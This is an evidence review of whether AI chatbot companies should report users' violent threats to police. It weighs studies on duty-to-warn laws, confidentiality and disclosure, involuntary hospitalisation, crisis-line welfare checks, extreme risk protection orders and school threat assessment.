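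Logs also record change over time. Silver and colleagues could establish the planning time for 34 of the shooters, and 77% of these had planned for at least a week, so a company might see a grievance turn into a plan. The Chinese hospital study offers some support for watching people over time. Predictions from patients' histories alone had an AUC of 0.80, and adding the nurses' weekly observations raised it to 0.87.

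But a longer log gives software more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 100,000, about 5% of harmless users who send 5,000 messages a year would be flagged at least once that year. A company could reduce this by judging whole conversations instead of single messages, but it would need to test whether that made the software miss people who mentioned a plan only once.

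Much of what helps predict violence may never appear in a chat log. In Victoria, the people at highest risk after a threat tended to misuse alcohol or drugs, to have a history of psychiatric treatment and to have been young at their first conviction, but those with convictions from before the threat were less likely to be violent afterwards. Warren and colleagues used these facts to identify 67% of the people who went on to be violent and 71% of those who did not, although they tested their formula on the same people they had used to build it. A chatbot user may mention some of these things, but the company can't check whether they are true. It also usually can't tell whether the user owns a gun. Of the shooters the FBI studied, 35% already owned one before they began preparing.

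Even people who know the student can have trouble recognizing a joke. According to K-12 Dive, researchers who studied school shooting threats found it difficult in 40% of cases to tell whether the threat was real or a joke. Many threats are neither jokes nor signs of a clear intention. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* describes 77 adolescents whom doctors referred for psychiatric evaluation after they threatened a school massacre. Three (4%) had been joking, and 14 (18%) clearly intended to do it. Most of the others had been thinking about a massacre without a clear intention. The doctors may have screened out the obvious jokers, so the share of jokes among all such threats is probably higher.

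Psychiatrists could examine these teenagers and speak to their parents, but a company's reviewer cannot do either to check whether a user was joking or keeping a diary. Fiction is equally hard to distinguish from a real threat, as the false alarms over homework in Lawrence suggest.

Unlike a reviewer who reads the log later, a chatbot can ask the user straight away whether he is writing a story, whether he has a gun and what he means to do with it. His answers might settle many innocent cases, but someone planning an attack can also say he is writing a novel. A school could check that answer with his parents or friends, but a company usually can't without telling them what he wrote, which would itself be a report.

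## Whether the prospect of being reported stops people from talking

A reviewer can judge only what a user chooses to write. Kipnis and Justice Clark predicted that dangerous people would say less if they knew a listener might report them, but neither measured this. Researchers have since tested parts of the prediction on teenagers, soldiers and patients. Testing it on people planning to kill someone would be much harder, because they are rare and have little reason to volunteer for a study.

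### A recorded doctor and three promises

The best-designed test is a randomized trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). They recruited 562 students at three suburban high schools in California and played each of them one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment, chosen at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

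When the doctor made either promise, 46.5% of the students were willing to talk about sensitive subjects (sex, drugs and mental health), compared with 39% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. The promises made a bigger difference to whether students would return:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 of 175 (53%) |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 122 of 196 (62%) |
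| Completely confidential | 137 of 190 (72%) |

Adding exceptions put off about one in seven of the students who would otherwise have come back. This supports Kipnis and Clark, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A simple calculation from these numbers suggests that the true gap between the last two rows could be anywhere from less than 1 to about 19 percentage points.

The first two rows support Kipnis less. A doctor who said confidentiality had exceptions did no worse than one who didn't mention confidentiality, and may have done better, although chance could explain that difference. People who hear nothing about confidentiality may assume they have none. If so, a company that explained exactly when it calls the police might not lose many users' trust, and might even gain some.

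More than half of the students were unwilling to discuss the sensitive subjects even after being promised confidentiality, so most of their reluctance had other causes, such as embarrassment.

The trial measured what students said they would do after hearing a recording, with nothing at stake. The students were probably thinking of their parents, not the police. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 high school students, and a quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among students with a regular doctor, 86% said they would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use that they wanted to keep private.

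*A Matter of Trust*, a review of research on confidentiality with minors, concludes that even a short conversation about confidentiality seems to make teenagers more willing to talk. It also cites a study in which most teenagers had never had that conversation with their mental health provider, so many patients decide what to say without knowing the confidentiality rules.

### Soldiers who had to give their names

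US soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan have to answer questions about their mental health on a form that identifies them. In 2008, 1,712 soldiers from one infantry brigade also answered an anonymous survey with the same screening questions at about the same time. Depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), suicidal thoughts and interest in getting help were two to four times as common in the anonymous answers.

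If the anonymous answers were honest, the official form missed between half and three-quarters of the soldiers with these problems. Unlike Ford's students, the soldiers were describing their own lives, and answering the official form honestly could have had real consequences. But nearly a third of the soldiers invited to take the anonymous survey didn't take it, so the two sets of answers may not come from quite the same people.

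Anonymity also protects people from much more than being reported. A soldier may worry that an honest answer will hurt his career or his standing with his unit. Among soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, only about 20% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. That seems low if fear explains the whole gap between anonymous and official answers. A similar comparison in the British armed forces found that more people reported PTSD symptoms when they were anonymous, but found no such effect for more common mental disorders. So the size of the effect seems to depend on what people are asked to admit.

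These studies differ widely on the question Kipnis left open. In the earlier example of 100 people who really mean to kill, talking would dissuade 20 of them if the service never reported anyone. If a reporting rule stopped one in seven from talking, as the exceptions did among Ford's students, reports would need to prevent an attack 23% of the time to prevent as many attacks. If it stopped between half and three-quarters, they would need to do so 40% to 80% of the time.

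Someone planning a murder has more to lose by talking than a teenager or a soldier does, which suggests a figure towards the higher end. But Darren Zhou's case suggests that a reporting rule can stop people from talking only if they know about it and remember it while they are typing.

### Maryland's sex offender clinic

Maryland changed its law to require psychiatrists to report patients who disclosed that they had sexually abused children. Fred Berlin and colleagues, who treated sex offenders at a Johns Hopkins clinic in Baltimore, described the results in 1991. Patients in treatment had made about 21 such disclosures a year before the change, and they made none afterwards. The law also deterred undetected abusers from seeking treatment, and Berlin and colleagues found that it had not led to the discovery of more abused children.

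The fall in disclosures from 21 a year to zero is far too large to be chance. It is also almost exactly what Kipnis would predict, since the clinic had learned about these crimes only because patients thought it safe to mention them. But Berlin and colleagues studied a single clinic and had no similar clinic under the old law to compare it with. They also did not measure whether patients abused more children once they stopped talking about it, which is the question that matters most for Clark's argument.

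A chatbot's reporting rule would probably stop a smaller share of people from talking. The clinic's patients knew the law, saw their therapists regularly, and would have been confessing to a crime with a long prison sentence. Someone who tells a chatbot he is thinking about killing his boss may have committed no crime and may not realize that anyone could read the message. What happened in Maryland may be a better guide to how users who admit to past crimes would react.

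A broader reporting law may also fail to identify more victims. Grace Ho and colleagues (2017) compared American states that require every adult to report suspected child abuse with states that require it only of certain professionals. States with the universal rule did not confirm more cases of physical abuse, and a given report was less likely to be confirmed. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the universal rule caused these results. It is also weak evidence about whether the prospect of being reported stops abusers from talking, because most of these reports come from people who suspect abuse, not from abusers.

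### Homicide rates after *Tarasoff*

Clark predicted that the new duty would lead to more violence, and the economist Griffin Edwards tried to measure the effect in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raise a state's homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people. In a state with ten million people, that would be about 40 more killings a year. If he is right, these laws have caused far more deaths than any plausible number of warnings could have prevented.

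An earlier version, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, sets out the method in detail. States adopted these laws at different times, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its own law while allowing for what was happening across the country. Suppose homicide fell by 10% in a state that adopted the duty, but would have fallen by 14% if the state had followed the national trend. The method would count this as a rise of about 5%. In simplified form, his equation is:

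log of homicide rate = α × mandatory duty + β × permissive rule + other measured factors + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory duty" is 1 in any year when a state required therapists to act and 0 otherwise. "Permissive rule" is 1 in any year when a state allowed them to act but did not require it, and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national changes. Edwards also allowed each state its own long-term trend and adjusted for factors such as unemployment, police spending, alcohol taxes and other crimes. The number α is roughly how much higher homicide was under a mandatory duty than one would otherwise expect.

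His data cover 1981 to 2003. Because the *Tarasoff* duty concerns identifiable victims, he also repeated the analysis excluding killings by strangers. The ranges in the table below are calculated from his standard errors and show how far chance alone might have moved each estimate.

| Law in the state | Change in all homicides (95% range) | Change in homicides by non-strangers (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
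| Mandatory duty | +6% (0% to +12%) | +13% (+5% to +22%) |
| Permissive rule | 0% (−10% to +11%) | +6% (−15% to +33%) |
| Courts had only hinted at a duty | −3% (−11% to +7%) | −16% (−28% to −3%) |

The first row fits his theory, since the increase is larger among killings where the victim knew the killer. When he counted each law only from its first full year, the estimated increase in all homicides fell to 5%, with a range of about 1% to 9%. He found no sign that homicide was already rising before states adopted the duty. If the laws had merely coincided with a general rise in crime, they might also have been linked to car theft, robbery and other theft, but he found no consistent link.

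The other rows are harder to interpret. The second estimate is too imprecise to show whether permissive rules are safer, although Edwards recommends that states adopt a permissive rule or none. This estimate matters most to American AI companies, because they currently work under something close to a permissive rule. The third row fits his theory poorly. If therapists and patients react to the prospect of a duty, a court's hint at a duty should have had a weak effect in the same direction as a real one, but killings by non-strangers fell.

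#### How much weight the estimate can bear

About 80% of states changed their law in some way during the period, which gave Edwards many changes to study, but their timing is a problem. By his own list, 16 of the 22 states that clearly adopted a mandatory duty in those years did so between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murders in some American cities and not others. He adjusted for crack using federal cocaine arrests, which he had only from 1993, and drug-related deaths for earlier years. If crack hit the adopting states harder, his estimate of the law's effect could include some of crack's effect.

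Economists have since found that this kind of comparison can also give a distorted estimate when places adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades over the years. This is because the method partly uses early adopters as a benchmark for later ones.

Edwards also classifies the laws crudely. In his main comparison, he treats California as having the same duty throughout, although its legislature narrowed that duty in 1985. California, where *Tarasoff* was decided, adopted the duty before the data begin, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate. He lists North Carolina among the states where courts had hinted at a duty from 1987, but the state's Court of Appeals later refused to recognise one.

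The estimated 5% rise in homicides is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in the United States, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people who would have sought treatment if the law had not put them off. Even so, the law would have needed a very large effect on a fairly small number of people. The estimate has also fallen since an early draft, whose abstract is reproduced in a 2010 blog post titled *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*.

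Most importantly for AI companies, Edwards has no data on what patients told their therapists. He suggests that the duty could lead to more killings because patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or because therapists avoid the subject or refuse to treat anyone who seems dangerous. He does not try to determine which of these is responsible. If the cause is patients' silence, a chatbot that reports users could do the same harm. If the cause is therapists' caution, the nearest equivalent would be a company that fears a lawsuit and so bans users who seem dangerous or ends their conversations, which it could do even if it never called the police.

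#### Teenage suicides

Edwards (2013) found a similar pattern for suicide in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*. He estimated that teenage suicides rise by about 9% in states with these laws, while adult suicides do not change. He uses the teenage figures to test whether the threat of a report changes what happens between patient and therapist, and the adult figures to test whether the laws disrupt mental health care more generally.

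Teenagers may well be more sensitive to a loss of confidentiality, as the school surveys suggest. But the laws concern threats to kill other people, so it is unclear why they would stop a teenager who is only suicidal from talking, unless teenagers misunderstand them. The result is also hard to reconcile with the homicide study. Adults commit most killings, so a 5% rise in homicide implies that the laws kept many dangerous adults from getting effective treatment. Some of those adults would also have been suicidal, like the 16 people in the Australian study who threatened to kill someone and later took their own lives. There may have been too few of them to affect a state's suicide rate.

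Therapists' caution may explain part of the harm. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, examined laws on whether a doctor can be sued over a patient's suicide, and found that expanding psychiatrists' liability may have an adverse effect. These laws do not require anyone to report a patient. A plausible explanation is that psychiatrists who fear lawsuits avoid suicidal patients. If so, liability can cause harm even when patients have no new reason to keep quiet.

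### What therapists and patients say

Researchers can use surveys to ask directly about silence, which Edwards's data don't measure directly, and they surveyed therapists first. According to Edwards, a quarter of the therapists in Toni Wise's 1978 survey said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts since *Tarasoff*. In a 1993 survey by David Rosenhan and colleagues, 60% of therapists thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information.

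Edwards points out that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because they wanted courts to overturn a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. They could also have underestimated the problem, because they never met the people who decided against therapy.

Daniel Givelber and colleagues ran another large survey in the years after *Tarasoff* and found that 86% of psychologists knew about the ruling. Edwards also cites them as finding that psychologists had become 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily. If this is right, patients had a second reason to keep quiet, because they could lose their freedom as well as their privacy by answering honestly.

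Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 people who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists why, and 70% said they were afraid of being sent to hospital against their will. Blanchard and Farber recommend that therapists explain clearly what would and would not lead to involuntary hospitalization. This fits with Ford's finding that promising confidentiality with stated exceptions did no worse than saying nothing about it.

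Everyone in this study had hidden something, so it can't show how many suicidal patients hide things. It is also about hospitalisation, whereas OpenAI's usual response to a suicidal adult is to suggest a crisis line. If users understood the difference, fewer would have a reason to stay silent. But a user who has heard that "ChatGPT calls the police" may not know that the policy covers only threats to others.

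Reporting rules can also stop victims from seeking help. Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had contacted a national American hotline about violence by a partner. More than a third had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report what they said. A woman who tells a chatbot that her husband has threatened to kill her describes a dangerous person as clearly as he would if he told the chatbot himself. If she stops talking because she does not want the police involved, the company loses information that may be more reliable than the threats themselves.

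#### When treatment survives a warning

Clark also expected patients to stop trusting therapists who reported them, but the evidence on this is more reassuring. In a 1996 study by Renée Binder and Dale McNiel, nearly half of the trainee psychiatrists questioned had warned a potential victim. Those who had said the warning usually had little effect on their relationship with the patient, or even improved it.

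A patient may accept a warning if his therapist discusses it with him first, particularly if part of him wants someone to stop him. But the trainees were judging their own cases, and might not have noticed when a patient who stayed in treatment became more guarded. Such a study also cannot count people who kept quiet from the start, so the rule could deter many patients even if treatment continued after nearly every warning.

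AI companies do not handle threats the way these psychiatrists did. Anthropic, for example, banned the man who threatened Dario Amodei and notified the police, so there was no relationship left to repair. The reassuring evidence applies only to a service that tells users what it is doing and keeps talking to them afterwards.

### What people tell chatbots, and why

Many people confide in chatbots because they find other people harder to talk to. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgment. Some participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) told chatbots things they were not comfortable telling their therapists. If people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, a reporting rule could stop some of them from doing so.

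Fear of a report seems to be only one of their reasons, and seldom the main one. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. They could give several reasons for turning to a chatbot instead of a person:

| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62% |
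| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53% |
| Could not afford professional help | 31% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21% |

When participants had to choose their most important reason, only 6% chose one that involved distrust or fear of the system. An earlier study, *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), collected written accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. They also mostly described a lack of professional help or a fear of burdening others. A reporting rule would not change either reason for using a chatbot.

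Among the fifth of participants who were afraid of professionals, one worried that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her. People with such fears are the most likely to stop confiding in chatbots if chatbots begin to act as they expect professionals to. About one in six participants had no support other than AI, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

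Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says he is thinking about killing himself. Three responses kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a human. People who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the responses offering resources or a human 1.3 places higher on average. The gap was 0.5 places among people who had had such thoughts, and less than 0.1 among those with two or more signs of serious risk. The survey asked about being connected to a human, which is much milder than a call to the police.

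Participants rated openness about the limits of privacy as more important than emotional warmth, and second only to honesty about what the chatbot doesn't know.

#### Experiments with chatbots

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have told some chatbot users that the company might report them and then compared their messages with other users' messages. Two experiments are similar enough to be useful.

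In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a new chatbot with a particular privacy setting. Each person rated four of nine settings. Being able to delete a conversation or a whole account increased people's willingness to confide the most, and a majority said that control over what the company keeps was essential. Being able to keep conversations from being used to train the AI increased willingness much less. People also felt least protected by this setting, partly because it made some of them think of a use of their data they had not considered.

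A notice about police referrals might have the same effect. Even if the company promised to report only imminent threats, many users would learn for the first time that someone might read what they write. One participant said that being too honest about mental health could lead to "the police showing up at your house". Another refused to use any chatbot that could link conversations to her legally. But about one in six participants thought no setting could really protect them, and a notice may have little effect on people who already assume that nothing they type is private.

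The experiment has two limits. Participants, like Ford's students, were imagining what they would do. They all used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, so the study left out people who already avoided doing so because of privacy worries.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants had real conversations with a chatbot on two days. The chatbot presented itself either as a companion who remembered them or as a stranger meeting them for the first time in each conversation. People felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger when the first conversation was about emotions, but not when it was about facts. After a factual first conversation, they enjoyed talking to the companion more. The way a chatbot describes its memory can therefore change how comfortable people feel, but the experiment did not mention monitoring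 or measure whether anyone withheld something dangerous.

People also move between services to protect their privacy. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because they thought Anthropic's privacy terms were better. Anthropic has since reported several users to the police. When a user leaves, the company can't tell whether he has switched services or stopped talking altogether. The difference matters to Kipnis's argument because a user who has switched, even to a model on his own computer, is still talking to something that might dissuade him.

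#### What the companies could measure

In October 2025, after saying publicly that it might refer threats to the police, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The announcement therefore did not stop everyone from talking about suicide, but it concerned only threats to others, and a single estimate can't show how many people had stopped. OpenAI could learn a good deal without an experiment by comparing how often users wrote about suicide or violence before and after each announcement, and after the news coverage of Tumbler Ridge, but it has not published such a comparison.

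Even a sharp fall in threats would be hard to interpret, because people who were only joking or venting might stop first. In the earlier example, 56 future attackers and 1,000 harmless users of a service write about a mass shooting, so about 5% of them will attack. Suppose a well-publicised reporting rule silenced half of the attackers and nine-tenths of the harmless users. That would leave 28 attackers and 100 harmless users, raising the share who will attack to 22%. The company's reports would be right about four times as often, but it would hear from only half as many attackers.

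## What happens after a report

A report about someone who really means to kill helps only if the person who receives it can stop him. In *Tarasoff*, the police failed to do so. Researchers have studied several responses to reports, from telephoning the intended victim to confiscating a gun. The results vary widely, and one of the most drastic responses seems to harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

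### Warning the intended victim

Clinicians often cannot reach the intended victim to give the warning that made *Tarasoff* famous. In Binder and McNiel's 1996 study, *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, 22 trainee psychiatrists had issued a warning, mostly about patients in hospital wards and emergency rooms. In almost half of the cases, the trainee could not reach the intended victim and told the police instead. Of the victims the trainees did reach, nearly three-quarters already knew about the threat. From these figures, the warning seems to have been news to the victim in only about one case in seven.

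A warning may still help someone who knows about the threat but has not taken it seriously. People who were warned most often reacted with anxiety mixed with thankfulness, and most said they would change their behaviour to stay safer. The second most common reaction was to deny that the patient would ever hurt them. These accounts come from the trainees, and the study did not test whether warnings prevented any attacks.

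### New York's list of dangerous patients

New York tried reporting on a much larger scale after the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. Its SAFE Act requires doctors, psychologists, registered nurses and licensed clinical social workers to report patients who seem likely to seriously harm themselves or others. If county officials agree, the patient goes on a list for five years and can't get a handgun permit during that time, according to NBC New York. Professionals don't have to report a patient if they think they would endanger themselves or the potential victim by doing so, according to Broome County.

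Between 2013 and 2016, professionals reported more than 85,000 people, according to WNYC's *Advocates Warn Against New York Linking Gun Violence and Mental Illness*. Very few of them had a handgun permit that the state could take away. Fox News' *New York flags 278 gun owners as mentally unstable* describes a check of 38,718 names against the state's pistol permits that found 278 matches, or about one in 140. According to testimony quoted by MDedge, officials acted on only 11 of the first 6,000 reports.

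The other reports weren't necessarily mistaken. A patient can be dangerous without a handgun permit, and the list may stop him from getting one later. The check covered only pistol permits, so it would have missed people who owned only rifles or shotguns. But for the great majority of patients, the report led to no immediate loss of a legal handgun, and these counts don't measure whether violence or suicide fell.

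The people reported varied widely. NBC New York mentions two who had attempted suicide with guns and a man who had threatened a housing office worker. Six police officers had to take him to hospital. WNYC describes a retired police officer who went to a Long Island hospital complaining of insomnia. Sheriff's deputies disarmed him a week later.

### Involuntary hospital care

Doctors can also confine a dangerous patient in a psychiatric hospital, which stops him from attacking people outside while he is there and gives staff a chance to treat him. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined whether confinement makes anyone safer afterwards, using 16,630 emergency examinations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

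Most of these cases began with a report. A relative or friend who thinks someone is dangerous phones a county official, who decides whether to order an examination. Police officers and doctors can order one themselves. The police then bring the person to an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to hospitalise him for up to five days. A court can extend the stay.

Doctors try to hospitalise the people in most danger, so comparing hospitalised patients with released ones would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing doctors. A doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent one waiting, so which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance. Some doctors hospitalise people much more readily than others. After adjustment for the hospital and shift, doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64% of their patients, and doctors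 near the strict end hospitalised 93%.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

Effect of hospital care = (difference in outcomes between strict and lenient doctors' patients) ÷ (difference in the share they hospitalise)

Suppose a strict and a lenient group of doctors each examine 1,000 similar patients, and the strict group hospitalises 290 more of them. If the strict group's patients later face seven or eight more charges for violent crime, the method attributes these to the 290 extra hospital stays. That is an increase of about 2.6 percentage points per stay, which is what Emanuel and colleagues found:

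| Within three months of the examination | Borderline patients if released | Borderline patients if hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospital care therefore nearly doubled both risks. However, the result applies only to borderline patients, about 43% of the total, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. If every doctor would hospitalise a man who has just tried to shoot himself, researchers have no similar patient outside hospital to compare him with, so this method can't show whether hospital care saved him.

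Doctors in Allegheny County hospitalised 78% of the people they examined. Emanuel and colleagues consider this rate high and think a 2012 shooting at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh made doctors more cautious. Hospital care might help patients who narrowly qualify for admission in places where doctors hospitalise fewer people, because those patients may be more ill than the borderline cases in Allegheny County.

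A hospital stay may harm patients by disrupting their lives. Patients whose cases were borderline earned about $1,100 (19%) less in the three months after the examination if doctors hospitalised them, and they were more likely to move into a homeless shelter. Emanuel and colleagues found no evidence that hospitalised patients later used more outpatient care, which might have offset some of this harm.

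The study is preliminary, covers a single county, and counts criminal charges, which miss violence that the police never hear about. Among patients the police had referred, hospital care had no clear effect on violent charges. The police may have charged some of the people doctors released, which would have hidden any harm from hospital care.

Emanuel and colleagues also applied the method to an earlier step, the decisions of the officials who take the phone calls. Some officials ordered an examination after 73% of calls and others after 95%. An examination had no statistically clear effect on violent charges or deaths, but the estimates were very imprecise and leaned towards harm. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how a borderline report affects the person reported, but it doesn't settle whether such reports help.

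### Police visits and welfare checks

If a company refers a user to the police, officers may visit the user. The best figures on unwanted visits come from 988, the American crisis line, whose counsellors can send emergency services to a caller who refuses help. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports that one group of centres sent emergency services on about 2% of nearly two million calls. Of the callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk of suicide, roughly a quarter agreed to a visit and another quarter got one without agreeing.

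Those figures don't show how many visits prevented a suicide. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* adds that they don't show how many of the unwanted visits involved police officers and how many involved paramedics or others. In about one in seven cases, responders could not find the person. AI companies would face the same problem with users who have given false details.

Counsellors at some centres also send emergency services much more often than those at others. In 2007 one centre sent them on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of this gap, but a caller's chance of a visit probably also depended on which centre answered.

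In a policy statement, 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response" in preventing suicide. It still allows intervention without consent, because some callers would die without it. This argument is strongest when someone has already taken an overdose. Drapeau describes an earlier study of monitored calls in which 33 people were attempting suicide. Counsellors sent help to only six of them, and the crisis line later wrote stricter guidelines.

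Talking often makes a visit unnecessary. In a study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, counsellors thought that in 192 (39%) they had reduced the risk enough that nobody needed to intervene. The counsellors were judging their own work, but this somewhat supports Kipnis's view that a listener can prevent harm without a report. In the median American state, about 69% of contacts with crisis centres end without further help and 1% lead to a police dispatch, according to NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025).

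Police visits can also do harm. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police responses to arrests, injuries and shootings. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that, in data from December 2022, 21% of deaths involving the police were of people with a mental illness or a substance use disorder. It contrasts this with the share of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness, which is at most 5%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 21% includes milder illnesses and addiction. Neither figure gives the risk of a single welfare check, which would require knowing how many visits the police made.

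A visit can do harm even when no one uses force. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that the charity refuses to send anyone without the caller's consent. Young callers had told it that visits arranged by other crisis lines revealed to their families that they were transgender, and that some lost their homes as a result.

Facebook provides the closest precedent for an AI company. In 2017 it began widely using software to find posts by people who might be suicidal, and reviewers could alert local emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. That number shows that a technology company can run such a system on a large scale, but not how many of those people were about to attempt suicide or how they fared afterward.

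### Taking away guns

The most promising evidence concerns extreme risk protection orders, which let a judge temporarily take away a person's guns and stop him from buying more. *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders* reports that 22 states, Washington, D.C., and the US Virgin Islands have such orders. Police make most requests, though many states also let relatives apply. *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* examined 6,634 requests, about half of which mentioned threats to other people. Judges granted 77.5% of the longer orders that follow a hearing.

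Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, estimated that every 17 orders prevent one suicide. They followed 4,583 people in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington for an average of two years, and reasoned as follows:

1. Forty-five of these people died by suicide, 20 of them with a gun.
2. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, but only 2% of overdoses are. From such rates, the 45 deaths imply about 22 attempts with a gun and 794 by other methods.
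3. Without the orders, 39% of the people who used another method would have used a gun.
4. About 315 people would then have died instead of 45, so the orders prevented roughly 270 deaths.

If only 28% would have used a gun, as another study suggests, it takes about 23 orders to prevent one suicide. For people whose orders mentioned a risk of suicide, the two estimates are 13 and 18 orders.

The calculation is unreliable because nobody counted the suicide attempts. It infers 50 attempts from a single overdose death, which adds about 17 people to the estimated number saved, so the orders would look more effective if more people under them died of overdoses. The result also implies that almost 7% of these people would have killed themselves within about two years without the orders. About 2% of people treated in hospital for self-harm kill themselves within one year. Gun owners in a crisis may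 be at higher risk than those patients, but 7% seems very high, so the orders may save fewer lives than Swanson and colleagues estimate. But their method also ignores people who got help because of an order and never attempted suicide.

The basic reasoning is still strong, because most people who attempt suicide without a gun survive, and most survivors do not later die by suicide. Only eight of the 20 gun suicides happened while an order was in force.

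Studies of whole states are less conclusive. Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, estimate that these laws prevented 675 gun suicides in four states. That figure depends on a fall of 3.79 deaths per 100,000 people in the year after the laws passed. But gun suicides in those states averaged only 2.1 per 100,000, so for the estimate to be right, the rate would have had to nearly triple without the laws. Rochford and Ashok (2026), in *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, looked at all shootings that hurt or killed someone. They found declines in Massachusetts and Rhode Island and no change in four other states. They could not interpret the results for the remaining four.

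There is less evidence that the orders prevent attacks on other people. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order*, studied 679 Californians, most of whom had threatened someone else. Their rate of arrest for violence was 71% lower while the order was in force than in the six months before it. But it fell just as much among people whose files had no record of their guns being taken. Pear and colleagues suggest that the order itself may have deterred people or prompted them to get help, but warn that people may simply have calmed down after a crisis. Their study can't rule this out because it has no comparison group. In Washington State, a slightly larger share of people were arrested under an order than in the year before it.

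An order can take away guns only from someone who has them. About three-quarters of the Californian cases involved a person known to have a gun at the time, whereas only one in 140 people on New York's list held a pistol permit. Before going to a judge, the police can check official records and ask the family whether the person has a gun.

### Threat assessment teams

School threat assessment teams can choose a milder response, such as talking to the student and his parents, arranging counselling and checking on him over several weeks. In a 2012 trial, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 Virginia schools to use threat assessment guidelines or to continue as before. They compared what happened to 201 students who had made threats. Students in schools with the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension.

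The trial shows that a school can respond to threats with more help and less punishment. But it measured how schools treated students, and it was too small to show whether serious attacks became rarer. The larger studies from Florida and elsewhere didn't compare the students with similar students whom no team assessed, so they can't show how many attacks the teams prevented.

These teams can also correct an early mistake because they keep seeing the student. An AI company that has closed a user's account would need someone else to do this work.

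### Why nobody can yet judge AI companies' referrals

Police arrested Darren Zhou after a referral from OpenAI, and a woman in Florida after one from Anthropic. But a written threat can be a crime in itself, so an arrest doesn't show that an attack would have followed. A year without violence after a report doesn't show that either, because the user might never have attacked anyone even without a report.

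Officers' findings are better evidence. A loaded rifle and a map of a school would suggest a real plan, especially if the user had described both. Even then, the user might have abandoned the plan on his own, or the police might have learned about him from someone else. To estimate how many attacks referrals prevent, researchers would have to compare referred users with similar users the company did not refer.

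The Allegheny County study offers a way to do this. A company could assign difficult cases to its reviewers at random and record what each reviewer decided. Some reviewers would refer more users than others. Researchers could then use court and death records to see whether users assigned to the reviewers who referred more went on to commit less violence, and whether more of them died by suicide or were harmed during a police visit. This would intrude on users' privacy, because the company would need to identify people it had decided not to report and let researchers track them through those records.

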